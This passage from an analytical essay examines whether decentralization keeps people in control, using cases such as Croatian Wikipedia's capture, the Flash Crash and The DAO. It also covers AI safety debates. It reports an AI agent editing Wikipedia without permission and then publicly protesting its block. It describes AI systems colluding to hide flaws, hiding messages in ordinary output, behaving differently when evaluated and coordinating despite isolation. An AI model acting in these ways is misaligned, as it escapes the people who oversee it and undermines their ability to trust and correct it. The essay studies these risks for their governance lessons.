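Serbian Wikipedia used the same software and attracted similar nationalists, but Kharazian and colleagues found that it had largely escaped capture. One of its founders recalled making people administrators if they stayed for a month and bureaucrats if they stayed for two. Another editor described an even split between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also had rules for removing administrators. Only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits could vote in its elections, which makes it much harder to rig a vote with fake accounts.

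The researchers conclude that openness and formal rules together protected the Serbian edition. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two cases, and the Serbian edition also had more active editors (318 a month, against 181). Most interviewees saw capture as a threat, and the two former Croatian administrators the researchers contacted did not reply.

Editors had complained about the Croatian edition since about 2007, and several had tried and failed to regain control of it. In November 2020, a request for comment led to a ban on the leading administrator, known as Kubura, from every Wikimedia project (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* gives the Foundation a bigger role, saying it got involved after Kubura's fake accounts were discovered. Kharazian and colleagues give most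 of the credit to volunteers. The Foundation commissioned an outside expert to investigate, but that work began in February 2021, after Kubura's ban.

People outside the group that ran the edition rescued it, most of them volunteers from the wider Wikimedia community, and this took about a decade. In a report, the expert called the failure of earlier complaints a "significant weakness" in how the projects govern themselves, and a Foundation official admitted to *Smallbones* that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks. The case gives little support to the premise that decentralized systems are easier to correct, though a state that had captured its own official encyclopedia might have kept it for longer.

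Some dissident editors had moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which Croats can also read. This gave them somewhere to work but did little for readers. One editor described that edition as "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because search engines favour the national editions.

### Fast repair and slow capture

Most damage to Wikipedia is much cruder and disappears quickly. Halfaker and colleagues report that a program called ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. It could catch only the most obvious cases, and people using other tools dealt with much of the rest.

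Editors can revert an edit with one click, but they need time and knowledge to notice a subtle distortion. Quick reversal also helps whoever has more power, even when the tools work as designed. A former Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators had watched the public list of recent changes for edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style.

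English Wikipedia has resisted this kind of takeover. One experienced volunteer told the researchers that cliques exist there too, but pose little risk because mature editions have power structures that are hard to subvert. Size alone doesn't protect an edition, however. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia, a far larger edition than the Croatian, over what it called infiltration. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports concerns about election canvassing and the extortion of people with access to users' personal data. *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned* (1233 and Chan, 2021) reports that the Foundation also acted against 12 administrators. Editors have reported similar trouble on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

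Even the Serbian edition now looks less secure. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, including three administrators. Serbian magazines had reported nationalist and pro-government bias in the edition's articles. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection to one another, and they seem to have included both supporters and opponents of the government. The Foundation gave no public reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it ended a capture of the edition or made a mistake. In November The Signpost, English Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported another unexplained ban, of an Italian contributor who had apparently received no warning.

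The Foundation has something like the power of Pettit's doorkeeper over every volunteer. It has used that power sparingly, banning 93 users between 2012 and September 2021 by Hong Kong Free Press's count. But because the Foundation is strong enough to rescue a captured edition, it is also an obvious target. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) reports that Russian prosecutors have threatened a ban that would block the Foundation's websites in Russia and put Russians who volunteer for it at legal risk, even abroad.

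### Tools that leave the decision to a person

Much of the software that protects Wikipedia only makes suggestions. Huggle, for example, shows a volunteer suspicious edits one at a time, and the volunteer approves or reverts each with a click.

Halfaker and colleagues studied what happened to newcomers as such tools spread. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. To find out whether newcomers had simply got worse, the researchers and several volunteers rated the first edits of 100 people from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help held steady at around 80% from 2006.

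Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. By 2010, tools accounted for 40% of the reverts that well-meaning newcomers received, up from none in 2006.

Among all newcomers, being reverted with a tool was associated with about half the odds of staying, in addition to the effect of being reverted at all. The estimated effect was worse for well-meaning newcomers, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to severe. The tools also can't explain the whole decline, because newcomers became less likely to stay over the years even after the researchers accounted for reverts, and the steepest drop came while the tools were new.

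The tools did change how people behaved after a revert. When a newcomer tried to discuss it, editors who had reverted by hand replied between 56% and 67% of the time, depending on the year, while Huggle's users replied 7% of the time. Huggle's users still made every decision, but the software gave them a queue of edits to clear instead of a conversation with another editor, and it had no button for improving a clumsy edit. Counting how often they overruled the software would not have revealed the problem.

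### What a coloured dot does

Those figures are correlations, because people may choose a tool like Huggle for edits that already had problems. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, isolated the effect of a suggestion by studying a system on 23 editions of Wikipedia that scores each edit from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be damaging. If the score passes a threshold, a coloured dot appears beside the edit for volunteers who have turned the feature on. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, so a sudden jump in reverts at that point is probably due to the dot.

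The researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold. If *P* is the chance of a revert, *d* is the distance from the threshold, and *F* is 1 for flagged edits and 0 for others, their model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b d + τ F + c d F

Here *a* differs between editions, *b* and *c* allow for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase, and τ is the jump. At the lowest threshold τ was 1.23, so the dot multiplied the odds of a revert by e^1.23, or about 3.4. On English Wikipedia, the model gives these chances:

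| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 6% | 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% | 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% |

These figures give a rough estimate of Oberman's influence coefficient, ε, from real decisions. If a flag is treated as advice to revert, then 0.47 = (1 − ε) × 0.25 + ε, which makes ε about 0.3 for "likely damaging" flags. For "maybe damaging" flags, ε is about 0.12. Both are far above the 0.02 that decided an evenly split vote of 10,000 people. But a flag works partly by drawing attention to an edit that people would otherwise have missed, and whoever looks at it may then judge it independently.

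The flags also changed whose edits were reverted. Volunteers had long been suspicious of people who edit without an account, and near the "maybe damaging" threshold they were nearly three times as likely to revert those people's edits as edits by registered users. People without a user page, the site's version of a profile, also look like newcomers.

| Editors near the "maybe damaging" threshold | Reverted if not flagged | Reverted if flagged |
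|---|---|---|
| Without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| With an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| With an account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| With an account and a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Flagging reduced the gap in revert rates between people with and without accounts from about nine percentage points to five, and from 18 points to six at the "likely damaging" threshold. The gap narrowed even though the scoring model was biased against people without accounts. They were reverted no less often than before, but registered editors were reverted more. Flagging also increased the disadvantage of registered editors without a user page from under two points to nearly 11.

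To see whether the reverts were fair, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid them. For edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, from 3.1% to 2.8% and from 3.3% to 2.9%. That suggests fewer mistakes, but the third editor may have seen the same flag and trusted it too. Some editions also had bots that automatically reverted edits at the top threshold, so the results there are weaker evidence of how people behaved. And the method can't show whether introducing the system raised the total number of reverts, since volunteers who look at flagged edits have less time for the rest.

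### How editors decided on AI-written text

Language models brought a different problem, because they can write text faster than volunteers can check it. The first big dispute was with the Foundation, whose staff planned a trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles in June 2025. Although the Foundation has the power to ban anyone, it yielded on this matter of content and suspended the plan after volunteers objected.

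Volunteers then wrote the rules. A request for comment opened in December 2025 with a proposal to replace a narrower rule on AI-written articles, and support was nearly unanimous. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that the new policy took effect on English Wikipedia on 20 March 2026. It bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's basic corrections to their own writing if the model adds no content, and they may use a model to help translate articles from other language editions.

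Ukrainian Wikipedia's editors adopted their own version in May. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), anyone who translates with AI must know both languages and check the result carefully. The person who posts the text is responsible for it.

Enforcement relies on volunteers who recognize the signs of AI text. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) says that they look for problems such as unreliable citations and that their detection methods keep changing. They may well miss good AI text that somebody has checked properly, but it is also the least harmful kind. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that editors also blocked an autonomous AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and that it then published posts alleging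 discrimination against AI.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other founder, wants to keep AI in an advisory role. In an interview reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), he said that fabricated output had become less common in newer models but was still "very, very bad". He thought agents could usefully alert editors to obscure news they might otherwise miss.

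Rules like these need people to enforce them, and small editions often have hardly any. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition, often with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the edition, deleted most of its articles and eventually asked Wikimedia to close it, and Wikimedia agreed. Editing was as open there as on English Wikipedia, but too few readers could tell that the sentences made no sense. Translation programs for small languages are also trained partly on Wikipedia, so bad articles can make later translations worse.

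### What the users of a private assistant have instead

Several things protected Wikipedia in these cases, and a company's AI assistant offers its users weaker versions of most of them.

| Protection | On Wikipedia | With a private AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Anyone can see who changed what, and when | Users see their own conversations |
| Cheap reversal | One click restores a page for every reader | Users can ignore an answer, but only the company can restore an earlier model |
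| Many eyes | Everybody reads the same article | Each answer is private, and the next user may get a different one |
| Right to copy | Anyone may copy the whole encyclopedia | Only if the company publishes the model |
| Outside help | Volunteers from other editions, and the Foundation | Courts, regulators and journalists |

The public logs probably mattered most in Croatia. They preserved evidence for people who could eventually act on it, including edits the group had deleted from the articles, though they didn't stop the capture. A company could provide some of the same kind of evidence by publishing its assistant's instructions, as X did with Grok's, and a record of every change to them.

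Wikipedia's way of reversing errors would be harder to imitate in a chatbot. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a false date, later readers see the right one. A chatbot user who notices a false date can reject it, but others who ask may still get the same wrong answer.

AI assistants may also be reducing the number of people who check Wikipedia's articles. Every editor starts as a reader, but assistants use the articles to answer questions, and people who get their facts that way don't see the edit button. InternetUA reports that visits by people have fallen by 8% while visits by AI companies' bots have grown. Wales called the fall significant but not catastrophic, and Wikipedia can survive with fewer visitors because it is funded by donations.

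## Whether several AI systems keep one another in check

Wikipedia's editors can check one another's work because people write slowly enough for others to keep up. AI systems produce text, code and decisions much faster than people can review them. The case for decentralization rests partly on the premise that AI systems could check one another instead. If enough rival systems look for each other's faults, people might get reliable work from them without trusting any single one.

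### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler sets out a plan of this kind in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His premise is that powerful AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. Companies and governments already divide work that no individual could do alone, and he thinks AI systems can do the same.

Suppose a town wants to build a flood barrier. Several AI models compete to draft plans and criticize each other's drafts. People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialized agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. The AI agents do some of the work instead of only making suggestions, but people make the main choices and no single AI runs the project.

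The plan would fail if the systems colluded, for instance by all keeping quiet about a flaw that gave AI agents control of the town's pumps. Drexler doesn't assume that the systems mean well. He argues that collusion is fragile under certain conditions, and that engineers have ordinary reasons to create them:

| What makes collusion harder | Why engineers might want it anyway |
|---|---|
| Many systems | They offer more proposals to choose from |
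| A plot that fails if one member defects | Any critic can report a bad answer |
| Different histories and opposing aims | Varied critics find more faults |
| Few channels of communication | The parts depend less on one another |
| One-off decisions, with no memory of earlier ones | A fixed model gives stable results |
| No shared knowledge of the wider situation | Each system needs only the facts for its own task |

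A small calculation shows how the first three conditions work together. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for reporting a flawed plan, or 2 points if every critic stays silent and the plan goes ahead. If there are *n* critics, and each expects any other to stay silent with probability 0.9, silence is worth

2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

When there are at least eight critics, each scores higher by reporting the flaw than by colluding to stay silent about it. Silence is worth 0.77 points with ten critics, but 1.62 with three, which is more than a critic would get for reporting.

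But if the critics are copies of one model, each can expect the others to make the same decision, so silence is worth the full 2 points however many copies there are.

### How different the critics are

Spiro and others have found that models from different companies share many errors, so ten of them may be worth only two to four independent judges. A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%.

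The outside model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was different. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a small, cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The mixed pair still missed more than two in five errors. Song's experiment also gave its reviewers no incentive to hide errors, so it measures how often honest reviewers miss them but doesn't test whether reviewers would collude to hide them.

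Differences between models may matter most on hard questions. Tieman and Markou found a link between different writing patterns and fewer shared errors. It was about twice as strong on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, as on average across their ten tests, but it was statistically significant on only four of the ten. If the link is real, choosing critics for their differences would help most on questions whose answers people are least able to check.

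A single dissenting critic also isn't enough, because someone has to believe it. If nine critics approve the flood barrier and one objects, the objector may be the only honest critic or the only mistaken one. Critics rewarded for finding faults will also report some that don't exist. In an earlier study by Song, a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false alarms and found no more of the real errors.

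People would then have to judge between arguments they may not fully understand. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students often gave up correct answers when a chatbot argued against them. Drexler's plan should work better where a critic can prove its point, for example by supplying an input that crashes a program, than where it can only argue that a proposal is unwise.

### Memory and communication

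Commercial pressure often works against Drexler's other conditions. A system with no memory and no information beyond its own task would be hard to draw into collusion, but an assistant is more useful to customers if it remembers last week's work and can call on other agents. Companies have already built standard protocols that let agents find and communicate with one another.

Closing the official channels between AI systems may not stop them from coordinating either. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how AI agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking output, such as prices or product descriptions. It also cites tests in which models behaved differently when they seemed to be under evaluation, so it may be hard to keep models ignorant of their wider situation. In August 2026 the evaluation organization METR found that AI agents meant to be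 isolated had coordinated with one another.

Drexler can fairly reply that he said only that builders can create the conditions, not that they would arise on their own. But then somebody has to pick dissimilar models, decide which of them may communicate, and keep those limits in place as the systems improve. His plan therefore decentralizes the advice, while whoever designs the arrangement still sets the rules.

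### When the network itself is the danger

Drexler regards a division of labour among AI systems as a safeguard, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind see it as a possible source of danger. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that together can do what none can do alone.

In their example, four AI agents produce a financial report. One takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze trends. The first agent then assembles a report that none of the four could have produced alone. A network of agents with enough different skills could become generally capable even though safety tests on each agent had found nothing alarming.

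This could happen without anyone intending it, because narrow agents are often cheaper than the best general model, which gives businesses reason to connect large numbers of them. General ability might build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody releases a better program for assigning tasks, and there might be no clear moment to raise a warning. Part of the argument was that individual models were still too uneven in ability to count as general. That is less true now than it was in December 2025, but better models also make networks more capable.

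People could belong to such a network without controlling it. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that set the objectives themselves and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. To the people hired, this might look much like a suggestion-only system, because each of them could refuse a request. But the network could then ask somebody else.

Agents that are copies of one model and can communicate quickly would work together especially well, but Drexler says these same conditions make collusion easier. Pierucci and colleagues argue that even without planning to collude, agents that behave well separately can drift into harmful joint strategies by responding to one another, as pricing programs can. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

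Tomašev and colleagues propose 27 safeguards, based on the idea that agents should trade with one another inside a controlled market. About half of the safeguards need an authority with power over the entire market:

| Layer of defence | Number of safeguards | One that participants could run separately | One that needs a market-wide authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | 10 | Contracts that pay only when the work passes a check | A central register of every agent and its legal owner |
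| Safety of each agent | 6 | A sandbox around each agent | Overseers who can halt an agent and all the work it has passed on |
| Monitoring | 5 | Deliberate attempts to break the system | A map of all interactions, to detect clusters of agents that are becoming too capable |
| Regulation | 6 | Insurance | Limits on how much computing power one group can gather |

The researchers acknowledge that some central enforcement is necessary, but that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture it, then disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Safer agents may also cost more to run and lose business to less safe ones, unless the market rewards safety.

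Several layers of defence help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers failed independently in one case in ten, all four would fail together in one case in 10,000. But some of the safeguards use AI judges and overseers. If every layer relied on similar models, and a shared blind spot made those models fail in one case in 50, all four layers would fail together in at least one case in 50.

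A network of AI agents has one advantage over a single powerful AI. The agents have to send each other requests, payments and data, and an authority can record, tax or block those exchanges far more easily than it can interpret what happens inside one large model. Pierucci and colleagues use this idea to propose public rules for who may act, what others can observe, what penalties apply and how to review the evidence. The rules are meant to make obedience an agent's most profitable choice, whatever it learned in training. They could control selfish agents without making them trustworthy, but only if the agents cannot corrupt the enforcer.

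### How competition could disempower everyone

People might lose control even if AI systems never colluded and no network became dangerously capable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. A government funded by workers' taxes has reason to keep workers educated and reasonably content, and it also depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse its orders.

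Competition gives employers a reason to replace people. Suppose a firm spends 5% of its revenue on having staff review an AI's decisions, and its profit margin is 3%. While every firm pays for review, prices cover the cost. If the firm's rivals drop review and cut their prices by 5%, the firm must match them, and it will make a loss equal to 2% of its former revenue if it keeps its reviewers. Its managers may therefore abandon human oversight even if they want it. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it, so fewer people can take the job back.

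As AI does more of the work, institutions depend less on people. A state that taxes AI companies' profits could become like one that relies on oil revenue, with less need for its citizens' consent. If machines also staff its police and army, fewer people can refuse an order. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken as they did, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

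Using one institution to fix another may only move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become practically irreversible, even if people chose every step voluntarily and no AI seized power.

Competitive pressure to automate is the most serious challenge to the idea that dispersing decisions is enough to keep people in control, because dispersal helps create that pressure. A firm with no competitors could afford to keep its human reviewers. Managers at a firm with a hundred competitors can also refuse to automate, just as users can refuse a chatbot's advice, but refusing may put the firm out of business.

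AI systems that only make suggestions could be an early stage of the process. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone. If those teams win because their human members defer to the assistants, important work could stop reflecting human values even though a person still signed off on every decision.

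### Replies to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people who lose their wages won't necessarily lose their wealth. By default, humans will own the AI systems and the companies that use them. These owners can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. If the AI is truthful, it can also warn its owners that they are about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by all humans. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

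That would be little comfort to most people, who would be dominated by a few owners. Ownership may also give less control than Davidson expects. People with pensions own much of the stock market through their funds, but have almost no say in how the companies behave.

Davidson's reply also depends on AI development staying concentrated. He thinks the few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments could agree to stop a race that threatened them all. To make the strongest opposing case, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and competition too fierce for anyone to hold back. On this account, having more developers could make gradual disempowerment more likely.

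Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always a loss. Chin and colleagues accept that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger doesn't fly the plane but chooses the destination and can use a different airline next time. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would gradually lose both choices.

Another reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He thinks expectations about AI could set off protests, political movements and abrupt policy changes well before AI reached the abilities people feared, and that different countries could take different paths.

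There is already some evidence that people will resist AI systems. Wikipedia's editors banned most AI-written text, and tenants and governments sued RealPage. But those people still had power that others had to respect, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that would erode such power. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early. Davidson is less worried about timing and expects a slow process to give people time to study it and respond, with AI's help.

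According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a single central AI could leave people just as powerless as competing AIs could, even if it had to protect their welfare. People's ability to overrule the AI interferes with its goals, so it has a reason to weaken that ability. Requiring it to keep people well off does little to stop this, since people can be comfortable and still be powerless. A central planner could keep human reviewers that a competitive market would eliminate, though it wouldn't have to.

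### One project or several

The comparison with centralization is most concrete in the debate over who should build the most capable AI. Some proposals would merge the leading Western efforts into one. The research organization Forethought weighs up that idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and finds arguments on both sides:

| Issue | For one project | For several projects |
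|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western rivals to beat, and pooled computing power might extend the lead over China | Rivals can compete on safety and expose each other's failings, and a merger might prompt China to speed up |
| Security | Fewer systems to defend, and more money to defend them with | A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Power | Laws could limit what the project may do | Independent rivals are harder to remove than a legal limit |

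A longer lead over China could in theory make AI safer, because the leader would have time to pause before its systems became dangerous. But a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

Forethought is most worried that a single AI project would concentrate power. The project would have no comparable rival with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would probably work closely with the government, making it harder for either to restrain the other. A few insiders could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to themselves, then use it in a coup. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling something similar.

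A government could require the merged project to sell access and accept outside inspection, but it could also drop those requirements later. Forethought's best guess, though it is very unsure, is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, partly because it thinks misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce racing.

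In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competition between developers or states and the centralization of power were both among the five risks with the highest expected severity. If current practices continued, the experts put the chance of competition causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% on average. With practical safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for centralization of power but not for competition.

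That fits Forethought's view that governments could regulate a race more easily than they could restrain a single powerful project. But the figures are opinions, and slightly different wording could have moved a risk near the 10% threshold to the other side. The researchers also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than humanity losing control.

### The chance that somebody makes a dangerous release

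A simple formula seems to favour having few developers. Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous system over some period, and their failures are independent. The chance that one developer avoids a dangerous release is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the risk grows quickly:

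| Developers | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

Each of 20 developers would have to cut its risk to about 0.1% to bring the total risk back to 2%. Racing might push each developer's risk above 2%, though scrutiny from rivals could lower it.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety method they all rely on is flawed. If it is, each developer has a 20% chance of a dangerous release, and if it isn't, none of them has any. Each developer's overall risk is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 fails is now

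0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 9.9%

The usual formula gives a 33% chance that at least one developer fails, which exaggerates the danger of having many developers in this case. But it greatly understates the chance of several failures at once. The chance that four or more of the 20 developers fail together is 5.9%, compared with 0.06% if their failures were independent. Decentralization is supposed to leave sound systems that can help contain a faulty one, but a shared flaw could make many of them fail when people need them.

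The same formula also describes a benefit of having many developers. If each of 20 independent rivals had a 10% chance of discovering and exposing another company's dangerous plan, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would do so. That figure, too, would be lower if the rivals had similar blind spots.

The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. On average, 20 developers with a 2% risk apiece produce 0.4 dangerous releases between them, while a single developer with the same risk produces 0.02. The expected damage is equal if the single developer's failure is 20 times as bad. That failure could easily be worse still if the developer had no rivals strong enough to contain its AI. The formula leaves out the possibility that a single controller might do great harm without releasing anything, by using the system to take power.

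However, if a small company's model could help someone create a deadly virus, its release might do as much damage as a failure at the largest project. Rivals might be unable to contain the damage, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Twenty developers would then pose about 20 times the risk of one. The case for many developers is therefore much stronger if AI makes defence easier than attack.

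Forethought thinks that how well people design and govern the projects matters more than how many there are. One of its suggestions is to keep several developers but require them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model, which would give that body the power to stop them. Another is to limit a single project to basic training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would spread access to AI more widely, but everyone would be using models from the same source, which could share the same faults.

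## Stopping and correcting a system that has no centre

One of the earliest reasons engineers distributed systems was to make them hard for an enemy to stop. This fits poorly with the remaining premise in the case for decentralization, that a distributed system is easier to correct when it goes wrong.

### A network designed to survive attack

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, studied for the US Air Force how to keep several hundred communications stations connected after a nuclear attack. If all messages pass through one central station, an enemy can stop them all by destroying it. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) proposed linking each station to several neighbours and having the station itself select where to send a message next.

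He tested this on a simulated grid of 324 stations. After each attack, he counted the surviving stations still connected to the largest group. With about three times the minimum number of links, the network could withstand very heavy attacks and lose little beyond the stations hit. Past a certain level of damage, though, it broke up quickly.

An operator who needs to switch off such a system has the same problem as an enemy trying to destroy it. Suppose an AI program runs on 1,000 machines, any one of which can restart the rest, and an operator can shut down each machine with 99% reliability. The chance of shutting down all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At 99.9% reliability, it is still only 37%. Baran's network would be easier to disable, because its stations are useful only while they can reach one another. Dispersal therefore makes a system hardest to stop when each piece can work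 alone.

### Noticing, stopping and restoring

Correcting a system takes three abilities, and dispersal affects them differently. One is noticing a fault, which dispersal usually makes easier because more people are looking from different positions and no single party can silence them all. The exception is a fault that is visible only in the combined data, like the national shift in the seed app example.

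A fault is usually harder to stop in a system with no centre, because somebody has to persuade or force whoever runs each part to comply. People can stop using their own part without asking permission, but that doesn't stop the others. By contrast, the RealPage settlement could change the advice for thousands of buildings because it all came from one company.

Dispersing a system makes spare copies more likely to survive, which helps in restoring what was lost. But if the copies differ, nobody has the authority to decide which is right and make everyone else adopt it.

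### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the two agencies that regulate US stock and futures markets.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a program sells faster when other traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves, because their trades raise the volume.

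High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts being sold at first. But they and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000, and the outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level.

Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was built to do this when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, regardless of what had caused the fall. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

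The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery did not depend on the big seller stopping. Prices might still have recovered without the pause. An official advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee's members thought five seconds might be too short if major news was moving prices.

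The pause covered only E-minis, which trade on a single exchange, while shares trade on many. Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. They could do that because they kept the records and had the authority to change them.

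Economists disagree about how much of the crash the big seller explains. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence that the links between markets broke. Normally some traders buy wherever a price is low and sell wherever it is high, so a large seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in all of them. Without those traders, the fund could sell only to the buyers in its own market. If this is right, the crash happened partly because trading was spread across many markets.

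Others blamed the high-frequency traders. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices swing more. The later version reports that they did not change how they traded as prices fell. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a futures trader with manipulation that it said had contributed to the crash. The pause had taken effect at once, but investigators could not settle the cause for years, even with a record of every E-mini trade.

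### Who decided what to do about The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was an investment fund without managers. Its rules were a program on Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers keep a shared record of who owns what. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, in the spring of 2016. That was about 14% of all the ether in existence. Investors were to vote on what to fund, with more votes for those who had put in more.

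People noticed the danger in time. On 26 May three researchers published a list of eight weaknesses in the fund's design and called for a moratorium. In early June somebody also found a bug. An executive at Slock.it, the company behind the code, assured investors there was no need to panic.

On 17 June an attacker began draining the fund. As Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, the attacker asked to withdraw money, then repeated the request before the program had finished processing the first one, and so collected many times over. The attacker took nearly 3.7 million ether this way. The fund's public code had let both critics and the attacker find its faults.

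No one had the authority to stop the program, but its rules delayed withdrawals, so the attacker could not spend the money at once. *'Will ETH Survive?'* (Shin, 2022) describes how Ethereum's developers gathered on Skype with the people who ran the currency exchanges and asked them to suspend trading in ether. Several objected. One argued that the fault was in the fund, not in Ethereum, and that reversing transactions once would invite governments to demand more reversals. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers tried to take the money back using much the same method, with partial success.

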